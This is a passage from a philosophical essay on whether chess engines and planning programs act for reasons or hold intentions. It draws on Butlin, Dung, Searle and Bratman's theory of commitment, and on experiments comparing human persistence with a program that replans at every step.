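which is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for the motorway and 1 × 8 = 8 for the back road, so the program chooses the back road. The risk of a jam on the motorway counts in favour of that choice. The program represents the risk as the number 0.3, and if that number had been 0, it would have chosen the motorway.

This is *goal-directed control*, choosing actions by combining a model of their outcomes with the values of those outcomes. Psychologists contrast it with *habitual control*, in which a system learns the value of each action directly. After many deliveries, a habitual program would have stored a 7 for the motorway and an 8 for the back road, without recording why. Suppose the customer then becomes stricter, so that arriving ten minutes late is worth only 5. The goal-directed program recalculates the value of the back road as 5 and switches to the motorway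 at once. The habitual program keeps using the back road until enough disappointing deliveries have lowered the stored 8. Experimenters can test for the same difference in animals by making an outcome less valuable and observing whether behaviour changes, a method called *outcome devaluation*.

Chess programs differ in the same way. If stalemate became a win instead of a draw, an engine searching under the new rule would aim for any stalemate it could force within its search depth. Leela Chess Zero's network, choosing moves without search, would keep avoiding stalemate in winning positions until someone retrained it. Butlin's argument, unlike Dennett's, can therefore explain why a program that searches has a better claim to acting for reasons than one that reacts from habit or looks up its moves. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and defines agency, in both natural and artificial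 systems, by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which is very nearly a definition of lookahead search.

The premises do not require the system to have learned its model or its values, so they seem to cover Stockfish 8 as well as AlphaZero. Even STRIPS might qualify, although it evaluates states only by whether they satisfy its goal. But the third premise refers to the system's goals, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) ties having a goal to a history of learning or selection. If that is right, the argument covers AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions, but may not cover Stockfish 8.

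### Dung's reply

Dung denies that forward search is enough for acting for reasons, though he gives search programs considerable credit. He describes agency on five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on some and below it on others.

| Dimension | What it measures | How a chess program does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | whether the system pursues goals and, at a higher level, whether it uses goal-directed control | well, if it searches |
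| Autonomy | whether it acts without prompting, and how far it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge | AlphaZero learned its evaluations, while people wrote those of Stockfish 8 |
| Efficacy | how far it affects the world without human help | poorly, since it acts only on a virtual board |
| Planning | how well it makes predictions over long periods, or decisions that depend on one another | Dung credits AlphaGo, an earlier relative of AlphaZero, with some ability |
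| Intentionality | whether it acts for reasons | in dispute |

The planning dimension involves no commitment, so a program could do well on it without having a plan.

According to Dung, Butlin describes only goal-directed control, which the first dimension already includes, whereas acting for reasons also requires that the reasons belong to the system as a whole. When someone reaches for a cup of coffee, her brain may calculate the results of several arm movements and select one. She doesn't experience these calculations and can't reflect on them. If calculating outcomes and acting on the result were enough, she would have reasons for the exact path of her hand. Most people would say she had a reason for picking up the cup but none for the path.

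A defender of Butlin could answer that the example depends on a contrast between the woman, who has reasons of her own, and a part of her that carries out the motor calculation without her knowledge. In AlphaZero, the search determines every move, and there is no wider subject who is unaware of it. But the lack of a wider subject does not turn a calculation into somebody's reasons. Suppose engineers copied the motor calculation into a robot arm that only reached for cups. People who already believe that search programs act for reasons would say that the arm does too, and everyone else would deny it. So the example is unlikely to change anyone's mind, and more depends on what else Dung thinks a calculation would need.

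He proposes two conditions that would together be enough. The first is that the system has beliefs. He follows Newen and Starzak in taking a belief to be information that the system can combine with other information and with different motives. This information has some internal structure, such as parts that represent objects and properties, and the system adjusts it in response to new evidence. The second condition is that the system can consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them.

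Dung thinks some present-day model-based systems could conceivably have beliefs in this sense. An alpha-beta engine keeps information and motive unusually separate, because its information about how the pieces move is independent of its evaluation function. A programmer could reverse the scores and the same engine would try to lose. However, the new motive would come from the programmer. The engine also clearly fails the second condition, because although it can calculate that a capture loses the game, it can't assess whether winning material was ever a good reason for capturing.

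### Animals and small children

If acting for reasons required reflection, many animals and small children would never do it. In an example from Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everyone would expect the mouse to go to the cheese, and it seems natural to say that it avoids the other hole because of the cat. A two-year-old pushes a chair to the kitchen counter because the biscuits are up there. She seems to have a reason for moving the chair, though she could not say whether it is a good one.

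Dung leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some less sophisticated way than by reflecting on them, and he lists "perhaps intelligent animals" among the beings that might qualify. The two-year-old might then qualify too, but this weakens his reply to Butlin. If she can own her reasons without reflecting on them, Dung needs to say what she has that a search program lacks. He could point to her beliefs, since she can use what she knows about chairs for climbing, sitting or hiding, whereas a chess engine uses its information about knights only to win at chess. But this objection might not apply to a search program with a broader model.

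Another option is to grant that such cases are intelligent but deny that they are actions for reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes unreflective actions that are sensible ways of achieving a purpose, although the agent need not be aware of having any reasons. The agent cares only about the outcome, and its apparent concern with being rational is "entirely nature's doing". When someone acts for a reason, by contrast, awareness of the reason as a reason is part of what causes the action. The mouse would presumably belong with the unreflective agents. An engine's apparent concern with rationality would be its programmers' doing, and it is not obvious that the engine cares about the outcome either, since it only has a number for it.

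The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that merely explain an action from *motivating reasons*, which the agent takes to favour the action and which guide her in acting. Everything a machine does has an explanation, so Butlin needs the van program to have motivating reasons. It has them if taking something to favour an action requires only representing a result as valuable and choosing accordingly. If it requires thinking of something as a reason, neither the program nor the mouse has them.

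The weaker reading fits better with how people talk about animals and small children. It still excludes purely habitual systems, and Dung notes that it is unclear how widespread goal-directed control is among animals. This reading is also close to Butlin's claim, since he presents action for reasons as one form of agency among several.

### Searle's objection

John Searle's objection applies even to the weaker reading, because he denies that the machine represents anything to itself. In "I Married a Computer", a 1999 review of a Ray Kurzweil book for The New York Review of Books, Searle did not dispute that Deep Blue searched ahead and scored positions, using what IBM said were about 8,000 factors. But he argued that the symbols meant nothing to the machine. They stood for chess only because people had decided they did, and could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.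 Kasparov, by contrast, was in Searle's view consciously studying the board and planning his strategy. If Searle is right, Butlin's first two premises are false of Deep Blue and of every other program.

Searle supported this with a thought experiment he called the Chess Room. A man who cannot play chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a chessboard. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes out more symbols. With a good enough book he will win games, and people outside will think he understands chess, but he does not. Searle concluded that no computer could come to understand chess just by running the program, since the man runs the same program when he follows the rule book.

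Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only the central processor. Any understanding would belong to the whole system, including the program and the notes the man would need to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Dennett made a similar point in 2007 when he asked what neurons know about chess. Searle answered that the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and neither does the whole system. The comparison with neurons shows that a whole can understand something none of its parts understand, so Searle cannot infer from the man's ignorance alone that the room doesn't understand chess, though the comparison doesn't show that the room does understand it.

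A more specific reply to the remark about baseball and dance steps is that the rules of chess are what make a game chess, which is why people can play it with bottle tops or by post. If a program handles symbols according to all the rules of chess, those symbols have the structure of chess, and they could stand for baseball plays only if someone invented a baseball that matched chess move for move. Searle could answer that structure is not meaning, and that the match exists only for people who interpret the symbols. This answer is harder to defend for Shakey. Its symbols for boxes changed when its camera registered boxes, and they led it to push those boxes, whether or not anyone was watching. Searle would probably say that the camera only supplied more symbols.

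His argument would apply equally to a program with a store of adopted plans or a rule against reconsidering them, since these would also consist of symbols. It is therefore an objection to the idea that computation of any kind could be enough for a mind, and it gives no special reason to think that commitment is what search programs lack. Dung avoids part of the dispute by defining his five dimensions without reference to conscious experience, though he leaves open whether some forms of agency require it.

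### Reasons that refer to later moves

If Searle is wrong and the weaker reading is right, an engine that gives up a rook to begin a forced mate acts for a reason, namely that the sacrifice leads to mate. That reason refers to moves the engine has not made yet. The sacrifice is a blunder unless the right moves follow, and the search scores it as if they will, because the score is based on best play from both sides.

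This assumption resembles an intention, but it may only be a prediction. A man who knows his weaknesses may intend to stop at two drinks tonight while expecting to have a third. Butlin's premises describe a single choice, so they can be true of an engine whether or not it has settled on later moves. An engine could therefore have a reason for every move of the mate, worked out afresh each time, without ever intending a move in advance.

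## What intention requires and what a search program has

Bratman characterises an intention by its role in an agent's reasoning and action, and by the norms that apply to it. We can therefore look for intentions in a chess engine without first deciding whether the engine has a mind. If the engine stores something that plays the same role and is subject to the same norms, it has at least the functional core of an intention.

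### Roles and norms

Suppose a woman decides in the morning to go to the theatre tonight instead of a piano concert. Her decision settles how she will spend the evening, and it can do so even if she found the two equally attractive. On the theory Bratman sketched in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, it also shapes what she thinks and does next. She normally won't reopen the question, and she now has to work out how to get to the theatre. She can no longer consider dinner with a friend at eight. When the evening comes, she will normally set out without deciding again.

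Two norms apply to her plans. *Strong consistency* requires that she could carry out all of them together if her beliefs were true. *Means-end coherence* requires her to fill in the means by the time she needs them, so if she believes that she has to book by noon, she can't leave the booking until the afternoon. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman points out that he could want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational, but that it would be irrational to intend both.

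The resistance to reconsidering has limits. Suppose the woman reaches the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, or hears that a string quartet is playing nearby. If she reconsidered, she might reasonably choose the quartet. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans, such as a friend's plan to meet her after the play. If these drawbacks outweigh what she would gain from the quartet, Bratman holds that she can reasonably go to the play, even though she would reasonably have chosen the quartet if she had started from scratch. He considers this central to the idea that intentions involve commitment.

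People rarely calculate whether reconsidering a plan would be worth it. They rely on habits, which Bratman counts as reasonable if they serve a person's desires well enough in the long run. Some discoveries override these habits. If the woman learns that the theatre has closed, she has to reconsider. She also has to if it is obvious to her that changing her plan would be worth the trouble, unless she has reason to distrust her own judgment.

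### Two targets and a knight fork

Bratman's argument about the two linked video games depends on the norm of consistency. The player sensibly tries for both targets although he knows that he can't hit both. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, his two intentions would violate the norm. A critic could reply that the player only intends to hit one target or the other, and that hitting one or the other is also all he does intentionally.

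Bratman answers with a contrasting case. Someone with a single gun, who can aim only roughly at two targets close together, hits one of them. It is natural to say that she intentionally hit one of the two, but not that she intentionally hit that particular one. In the video games, the player guides each missile by watching its own target, and he stops trying for the first target because he sees that he has hit it.

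A knight fork looks like a chess version of the linked games. An engine moves its knight to attack both the opponent's queen and a rook. The opponent can save only one and will recapture the knight after it takes the other, so the engine can win either piece but not both.

The forking move is closer to the case of the single gun. One move threatens both pieces, and a sensible player could intend at most to win whichever piece the opponent leaves behind. Once the queen has moved away, the knight has only the rook as a target, and a player could intend to capture it without conflict. The fork therefore doesn't show that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it, which is what the video games are supposed to show. It is more useful for showing what kind of states the engine has before the opponent replies.

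At that point, the search has given high scores both to positions where the knight has taken the queen and to positions where it has taken the rook. These scores are compatible, just as wanting to play basketball is compatible with wanting to finish the paper. Intentions to make both captures would conflict. The principal variation contains only one of the captures, for example the knight taking the rook after the queen retreats, and it would be a mistake for it to contain both. But a forecast that contained both would also be mistaken, so the demand for consistency doesn't show whether the principal variation is an intention or a forecast.

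The philosopher H. P. Grice held that to intend something is to will it and to believe that one will do it as a result. The principal variation seems to offer something like both, since it contains the moves that score best for the engine and serves as a forecast of what the engine will play. But the engine's later move doesn't result from that line. The engine will take the rook because a new search, after the opponent's reply, finds that this is the best move, and it would still do so if someone deleted the old line in the meantime.

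Bratman rejects Grice's account for people too. He could intend to stop at the bookstore on the way home while doubting that he will, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bike. Requiring only a belief that one is more likely than not to succeed doesn't help either. If someone has two unrelated errands and a 60 per cent chance of managing each, her chance of managing both is only 36 per cent. Under this requirement, she could rationally intend each errand but not the two together, whereas Bratman thinks that rational intentions have to be able to combine into a larger plan.

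### Persistent goals

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to make commitment precise enough to serve as a specification for artificial agents. They did this by stating when an agent can drop a goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives their definition of a *persistent goal*. In simplified notation, with PG(p) meaning that an agent has a persistent goal that the statement p be true, it is

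PG(p) ≡ G(L(p)) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ [(B(p) ∨ B(□¬p)) before ¬G(L(p))]

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □ means "always from now on". B marks what the agent believes, and G marks what is true in all the futures the agent has chosen. L(p) means that p is false now but will be true later. "p before q" means that if q ever becomes true, p becomes true before it.

A courier has a persistent goal that a parcel be at the office if she has chosen for it to be there later, believes that it isn't there yet, and won't give up the goal until she believes either that the parcel has arrived or that it never will. On this theory, to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it, so doing it by accident doesn't fulfill the intention.

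An engine's aim of winning comes close to meeting the definition, because the engine plays for a win until it has won or its search can't find a way to win. But it keeps this aim mainly because its program contains no step for giving it up. The engine has no persistent goal of playing a particular planned move, such as the fourth in its principal variation, because it drops that move as soon as another scores higher, even though the move is still possible.

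### Little Nell

The rule for dropping goals is hard to get right. In 1982 Drew McDermott, who later defended Deep Blue's intelligence, made this point with a story about Little Nell, who is tied to a railway track. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) retells it. Dudley learns that a train is coming, works out that he has time to untie her, and forms the intention to do so. Because he is confident that he will carry out his plans, he also comes to believe that Nell will be saved. When he then reviews his intentions, he sees no point in intending to bring about something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train kills her.

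Dudley's rule is often sensible. In Thomason's example, Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, then hears that a visiting friend will bring some, so he can reasonably drop his intention. The problem is to find a rule that allows this but still requires Dudley to go to the railway.

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, Dudley goes to the railway. He can drop the goal of saving Nell only if he believes that she is already safe or that he can no longer save her, so believing that she *will* be safe is not enough. But for the same reason, Alex would have to keep his intention to buy beer. Thomason lists seven good reasons for dropping an intention, including a better opportunity and news that removes the reason for wanting the result, and the definition allows only two of them. He thinks such resolute agents might make good robot servants, whose main goals are commands. Rao and Georgeff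 (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, called this kind of agent "fanatically committed". They noted that Cohen and Levesque also described a relativized commitment, which an agent can drop when specified conditions hold, so Thomason's complaint applies mainly to the basic definition.

Thomason's own rule is that an agent should drop an intention if she believes the goal would be achieved even if she acted on no plan to achieve it. He says "no plan" because Dudley might have two equally good routes to the railway. If he didn't take the first, he would save Nell by taking the second, but that is no reason to take neither. To apply the rule, Dudley can ask what would happen if he carried on with the breakfast, dishes and novel he had planned before he heard the news. Nell would die, so he should keep the intention. Alex would have his beer without any plan of his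 own, so he can drop his intention.

A search program makes a similar comparison whenever it chooses a move. An engine that predicts it will win by a forced mate still chooses a move that preserves the win, because it also scores the moves that would give it up. It therefore avoids Dudley's mistake without a rule about when to drop an intention. It could still make a related mistake if it gave every forced win the same score. In a position where almost any move preserved a forced mate, it could shuffle its king back and forth for dozens of moves, each time correctly calculating that the win was still available. A programmer can prevent this by scoring quicker mates higher.

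Persistent goals permit a similar delay. As Creel explains, Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a goal forever. An agent must therefore drop a persistent goal eventually, and it can do so only after coming to believe that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. If the agent never comes to believe that the goal is impossible, and its beliefs about success are always correct, the goal will be achieved. But the proof does not require the agent to act. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that it would apply even to the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of a mountain.

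Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, responded by adding an assumption against endless procrastination. Unless the agent comes to believe that the goal is impossible, it must at some point have in mind an action that it believes will achieve the goal. Singh had also objected that an agent could never intend the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe it hasn't yet done what it has just done. Their revised theory avoids this by having the agent intend an action together with an outcome. A lumberjack can then intend each new stroke of the axe, since each makes a deeper cut.

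### A chess engine role by role

The table compares an alpha-beta engine such as Stockfish with PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans STRIPS made for Shakey.

| Role or norm | Alpha-beta engine | STRIPS with PLANEX |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a question | The search settles the next move only. | STRIPS settles a whole sequence of actions. |
| Resisting reconsideration | The engine searches again on every turn. | PLANEX keeps the plan as long as one of its kernels holds. |
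| Posing problems about means | The search works out how to reach good positions, but the next search has no duty to complete the old line. | When no kernel holds, STRIPS looks for a way back to the old plan. |
| Ruling out incompatible options | Every legal move is open on the next turn. | PLANEX considers no other actions while the plan works, but it has no second plan to protect. |
| Controlling action when the time comes | The chosen move does. Later moves in the line depend on later searches. | The stored plan does. |
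| Consistency | Every line follows the rules of chess, as a correct forecast would. | STRIPS checks that each action's preconditions will hold, and PLANEX checks the plan against new information. |
| Means-end coherence | The line already consists of complete moves, so there are no means to fill in later. | PLANEX can fill in placeholders in a general plan as the robot proceeds. |

An intention can rule out an option that is better than any of those left. A woman who has decided to go to the theatre doesn't consider dinner at eight, although she might have enjoyed it more. Alpha-beta pruning also rules out options, but it never changes which move the search chooses.

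The engine comes closest to having an intention when it has found a forced mate. If the opponent plays the predicted replies, the engine usually follows its principal variation, and an onlooker would see it carry out every step. But if it finds a shorter mate, it will switch at once. To tell whether it was ever settled on the first mate, we have to consider what it would do if another line looked better.

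### Would a stored line hold against a slightly better one?

Engines keep some results from one move to the next, which can reduce later searching. Intentions also save thinking, so these stored results might seem to be simple intentions. They are more like intentions if they restrict what the engine will choose than if they only help it choose sooner.

One way to test this is to give the engine a slightly better alternative to its stored line. Suppose the stored line scores 100 centipawns and a quiet move that the last search underrated would score 102. An alpha-beta engine examines the stored move first, but it plays the quiet move once it has found the higher score, even though the difference is only two centipawns.

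Switching to a better move doesn't by itself show that the engine lacks commitment. By then the engine has already done the work of finding the move, and none of its other plans depend on the old line. On Bratman's view, a person who could plainly see that a change was worth making should also make it. A fairer test is whether the stored line stops the engine from looking for a better move it hasn't yet found. In an ordinary engine it doesn't, because the engine searches every time.

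PLANEX does better on this version of the test. Suppose a door opens while Shakey is on its way around the building, creating a slightly shorter route. As long as a kernel of the old plan holds, PLANEX continues with it without calling STRIPS for a new one. It would do the same if the new route saved an hour, so its plans are more stable than Bratman would think reasonable. *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (McDermott 1992) describes an agent that acts on a stored plan while a planner tries to improve it. The stored plan controls what the agent does, but the planner replaces it whenever a new plan looks even slightly better.

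A Monte Carlo program that reuses part of its search tree can show some resistance to changing its move. Suppose it keeps 400 simulations, of which 390 followed a rook move and 10 a bishop move, and has time for only 300 more. Even if all 300 follow the bishop move, it will have only 310 visits. If the program plays the move with the most visits, as AlphaZero did in match play, it will play the rook move, even though the bishop move may now have a slightly better average. With a few thousand more simulations, the bishop move could overtake the rook move.

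The old visits influence the search as evidence about the rook move, though their effect resembles commitment. They would count just as much if someone had copied them from another program that had searched the same position. The woman's decision to go to the theatre commits her to going without being evidence that the play is good, and it doesn't commit a stranger who has the same tastes and information but hasn't decided anything.

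The transposition table can stop an engine from reconsidering a position, because a stored score can replace a new search. But the score only estimates how good the position is and doesn't settle whether the engine will aim for it. In this respect it resembles a belief. Someone who has worked out that the bus to the theatre takes twenty minutes doesn't need to work it out again, but she may still decide to take a taxi.

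A programmer could make an engine keep its stored line unless a new one scored at least 20 centipawns higher. The stored line would then have some of the stability of an intention, but it would lack an intention's other roles, since it wouldn't rule out conflicting projects or give the next search a problem to solve. An engine that skipped some searches because its stored line was good enough would come closer to having an intention, because the line would then affect how the engine used its time.

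### Planning as simulation

These comparisons assume that the interesting question is what remains after planning. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, the 2026 conference abstract that defines planning as simulation, starts from the activity of planning. Because it counts deliberation as part of planning, it denies that an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. At best, in its account, an intention arises at the same time as planning.

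This is partly a disagreement about words. In Bratman's example, he has already decided to fly home on Sunday and is weighing a taxi against a bus. Because he intends to fly, he has stopped deliberating about whether to fly and started deliberating about how to get to the airport. He could use simulation for both. In the abstract's terms, his thinking before the decision would be "planning", while Bratman is more interested in the thinking that fills in a partial plan afterwards.

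A more substantial disagreement is about whether people choose ends before means. The abstract's example of getting a drink is plausible, because a person may choose the drink and the movement of her arm together. Choosing both together is less plausible for someone who decides to write a book. She can't simulate every chapter before deciding, and one reason to decide is so she can start working them out.

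The abstract can partly account for this, because it allows simulation at different levels of detail and groups small actions into larger units called *options*. In reinforcement learning, an option is a routine that, once chosen, usually continues until a stopping condition is met. A system that carries out an option this way has something like a commitment, but the commitment comes from the rule for continuing, which isn't part of the definition of planning as simulation.

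The two-stage tasks that the abstract describes are good evidence that people look ahead, but they don't show whether people settle on the second choice in advance. One person might decide on both choices at the start, while another simulates the second stage to make the first choice and then decides afresh when she gets there. Both could make the same first choice. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to wait until the first choice was made, then make a different second option slightly better and see whether the person kept to the original one.

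The abstract may therefore be right that much of planning consists of simulation, and an engine certainly plans in that sense. But the abstract's definition doesn't refute Bratman's account of being settled on an action, because it covers only how an agent finds an option, not what happens to the option afterwards.

### Would an ideal reasoner need intentions?

An engine may lose nothing useful by lacking intentions. In *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, Roy (2005) argues that ideal agents, who can calculate anything instantly and effortlessly, need no plans beyond the strategies of game theory. A strategy specifies an action for every point at which a player might have to choose, including points the player will never reach by following it.

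In Roy's example, a woman chooses between a football match and a concert, and her partner then chooses, knowing what she has picked. Both value football together at 2, the concert together at 1 and an evening apart at 0. She reasons backwards from his choice and sees that he will match hers, so she should choose football. His strategy is "football if she chooses football, concert if she chooses the concert", although he will never need the second half.

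People leave their plans incomplete because they can't work out every detail in advance. An ideal agent can, so Roy argues that it has no use for partial plans or for the general intentions that people fill in later. People's plans also record which of their aims matter most, but an ideal agent's preferences over outcomes already contain that information. An endgame tablebase is a practical example. It gives a best move for every position it covers, and a player who uses it gains nothing by resisting reconsideration, because looking up the next move is easy and the answer won't change.

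This supports one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions, that people have limited time and other resources for deliberation. His other reason is coordination. If someone knows that her friend seldom reconsiders a lunch appointment, she will be more willing to arrange her day around it. Suppose that Roy's couple had to choose separately and valued the two evenings equally, provided they spent them together. Neither could calculate where the other was going. An earlier agreement would help, and it might need no special stability, since each would want to keep to it as long as they expected the other to. But they would still have to settle on one of the two evenings, and they couldn't do that from their preferences alone.

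The toxin puzzle, which Bratman takes from Gregory Kavka, is a harder case for the ideal reasoner. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them sick but not kill them. In the philosopher Edward McClennen's version, a machine also checks that the person is capable of acting on the plan. The money arrives in the morning, before the time to drink. Someone who always chooses what is best from now on would see no reason to drink in the afternoon. If she knows this about herself, she can't form the intention at midnight, so she can't get the money, however well she calculates.

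McClennen concluded that it can be rational to adopt a policy of sticking to such intentions and then to drink. Bratman disagrees because a reflective person could see in the afternoon that drinking would do her no good, so keeping to the policy would be a kind of rule-worship. But he suggests that the answer may be different for the designer of a machine, who can build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best over the long run without having to persuade the machine to follow it each time.

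A chess engine usually has to stop looking ahead long before the end of the game, so Bratman's argument about limited resources seems to apply to it. But a limited agent can lack intentions even if they would be useful to it, and engines save effort in other ways. They prune lines, estimate the value of distant positions and reuse old scores, none of which requires settling on a later move.

Roy also suggests that plans help limited agents construct a manageable decision problem by filtering the options they consider. The rules of chess do much of this filtering for an engine, since they allow only a short list of legal moves each turn, and the engine has no other tasks to schedule. A delivery robot that shared a loading bay with other robots would have to decide which jobs to consider, and the other robots would need its arrival time.

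## What searching afresh at every step costs

If commitment adds anything to search, people should sometimes act differently from a program that always does what is best from its current position. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a difference in a simple computer game. Fifty students at Zhejiang University steered a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The researchers asked them to use as few steps as possible and offered a bonus for doing so, but did not mention plans or intentions. They also told the students that at each step the character had a 10 per cent chance of drifting into a neighbouring square other than the one they had chosen.

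### Two restaurants and a drift

The researchers compared the players with a program that treats the game as a *Markov decision process*. This is a description of a problem in terms of states, actions, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so it makes no difference how the character got to its square. The value of a state, V(s), is given by

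V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

where "max" means taking the action a that makes the bracket largest. R is the immediate reward, the sum is the average value of the states that might come next, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program starts with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. It then has a best move for every square. It doesn't need to search again after each step, but it acts as if it did, because its next move depends only on where the character is now.

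Suppose the character is six steps from both restaurant A and restaurant B, and the player presses the key to move one square closer to A. This would normally leave A five steps away and B seven, but the character drifts one square in the opposite direction, so A is seven steps away and B is five.

In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, a shorter paper on the same game, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues gave the program a reward of 30 for reaching either restaurant, a penalty of 1/30 for each move and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. Ignoring the small penalty and the risk of more drifts, going to B is worth 30 × 0.9⁴, or about 19.7, and going to A is worth 30 × 0.9⁶, or about 15.9. The program makes occasional random errors, as people do, but with these values it would step towards B roughly ten thousand times as often as towards A.

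In the last of the ten rounds, Cheng and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of drift when a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. The drift left the original restaurant two steps further away than the alternative. Even so, 35 of the 50 players still went to the original one, whereas the program did so in none of its 50 runs. No player suspected that the drift was deliberate.

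The players who persisted took two unnecessary steps, so the program, which searched afresh at every step, did better at the task. The difference in behaviour is hard to see unless something goes wrong. In the first nine rounds, where the drifts were random, players reached the restaurant they had first headed for 96 per cent of the time, and the program did so 92 per cent of the time. A step towards one restaurant usually makes it the better choice, so a program that reconsiders everything keeps choosing it.

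Some of the random drifts left the two restaurants equally far away, so sticking with the original choice didn't lengthen the trip. Players stuck with it in 30 of 41 such cases, and the program did in 26 of 52. These cases are few, but they measure commitment more cleanly because distance was no reason to choose either restaurant.

### Closing off options and looking past the next goal

In another experiment, 20 students came to crossroads where two equally short paths began. One path left both restaurants within reach, while the other led to only one. The program favoured neither path. When students reached the crossroads after four steps, they took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time, and after six steps 80 per cent. They had no reliable preference when they reached it at the start or after one step. Cheng and colleagues call choosing the more restrictive path *self-binding*,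 after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

They repeated the experiment online with 31 other people, who chose the single-restaurant path 64 per cent of the time after four steps but 34 per cent at the start. People who had not yet had time to decide apparently preferred to keep both options open. For a further 30 people, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both were reachable from either path. The preference disappeared even though the barriers were the same, so the shape of the crossroads could not have caused it.

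The last experiment resembled Pac-Man. Two dots were always on the screen, and whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared somewhere else. A player who had already settled on her next dot should tend to go for the old one, even if the new one was just as close. The 20 players did this about 57 per cent of the time (odds of about 1.34 to 1). They chose the old dot 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4 per cent of the time when it was five steps further away than the old one. Cheng and colleagues call this a *temporal leap*, because the player commits to a later goal before reaching the present one.

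In the curve they fitted to all the rounds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the old dot is 0.47 + 0.56d, where d is how many steps closer it was. The odds are even when the old dot is about 0.84 steps farther away, so the players' preference for it was worth slightly less than one step. The players also set off towards the old dot about 50 milliseconds sooner. But it had been on the screen for longer, so some players may have had more time to work out a route. Like a score in a chess engine's transposition table, a route worked out in advance can save time without determining the choice.

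### Intention or inertia

An even simpler possible explanation for the drift result is that a player tapping the left arrow taps it again before she notices that the character has moved the wrong way. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their shorter paper by pausing the game after each drift. Without a pause, 70 per cent of players went on to the original restaurant, compared with 30 per cent after a pause of either two or five seconds.

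Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from people having too little time to reconsider. But some people persisted even when they had plenty of time, and more than doubling the pause made no difference. These figures are provisional because the researchers were still collecting data and had tested only 20 people with each pause. With so few people, an observed rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 54 per cent.

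Players persisted more when they were not alone. The rate was 86 per cent when someone sat behind them, supposedly to help with computer problems, and 88 per cent when they believed a second person was playing on the same map. The first increase was of borderline statistical significance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people learn to keep to their intentions because it makes them predictable to others, and then do the same when they are alone. An audience might also make people hurry, leaving them less time to reconsider.

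Self-binding is harder to explain by inertia, because both paths were equally short and the preference depended on where they led. Cheng and colleagues also argue against the idea that people take the single-restaurant path because it gives them less to think about. They say the same motive should have applied at the start, where the online players preferred the open path, and that working out which path is open also takes some thought.

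They also concede that a very simple program would persist after a drift. It could pick one restaurant at random and ignore the other until it arrived. PLANEX, which sent Shakey back to the same box after a collision, would probably persist too. But nothing would make a program that picked at random avoid the open path, since that path doesn't hinder it. Self-binding is therefore better evidence of something like an intention than persistence is.

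Other researchers have found persistence in a task that required almost no calculation. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Both groups tended to stay with their choice even after it became the more demanding one. This suggests that people don't persist only to save the effort of replanning, though they may have acquired the habit in situations where it does save effort.

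### Won endgames that did not end

Searching afresh at every move once seemed to have an obvious drawback in chess. The forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* begins with a user's complaint that version 0.24.1 of Leela Chess Zero outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middle game on his computer, but gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames. He said it played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. This rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

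This is one user's experience, but the engine's design makes it unsurprising. Its network learned to predict the result of a game, and as a commenter remarked in another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a win counts as one point whether it takes 80 moves or 100. The engine can therefore keep shuffling its king, like the imagined engine that scored every forced mate alike. The king moves score lower only once the search can reach the fifty-move limit, because some of the lines containing them then end in draws.

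A player who had settled on a way to win would not have this problem, but the engine's developers tried to solve it without adding that kind of commitment. In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an additional network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. Haque (2021) describes it as predicting the number of plies, or single moves by either side. The developers hoped that the search would then take shorter routes to a win, with less "shuffling", though they were only beginning to train networks with the new output. In the thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Karlson Pfannschmidt told users that with the right settings the engine would favour the quickest win and would most likely shuffle much less.

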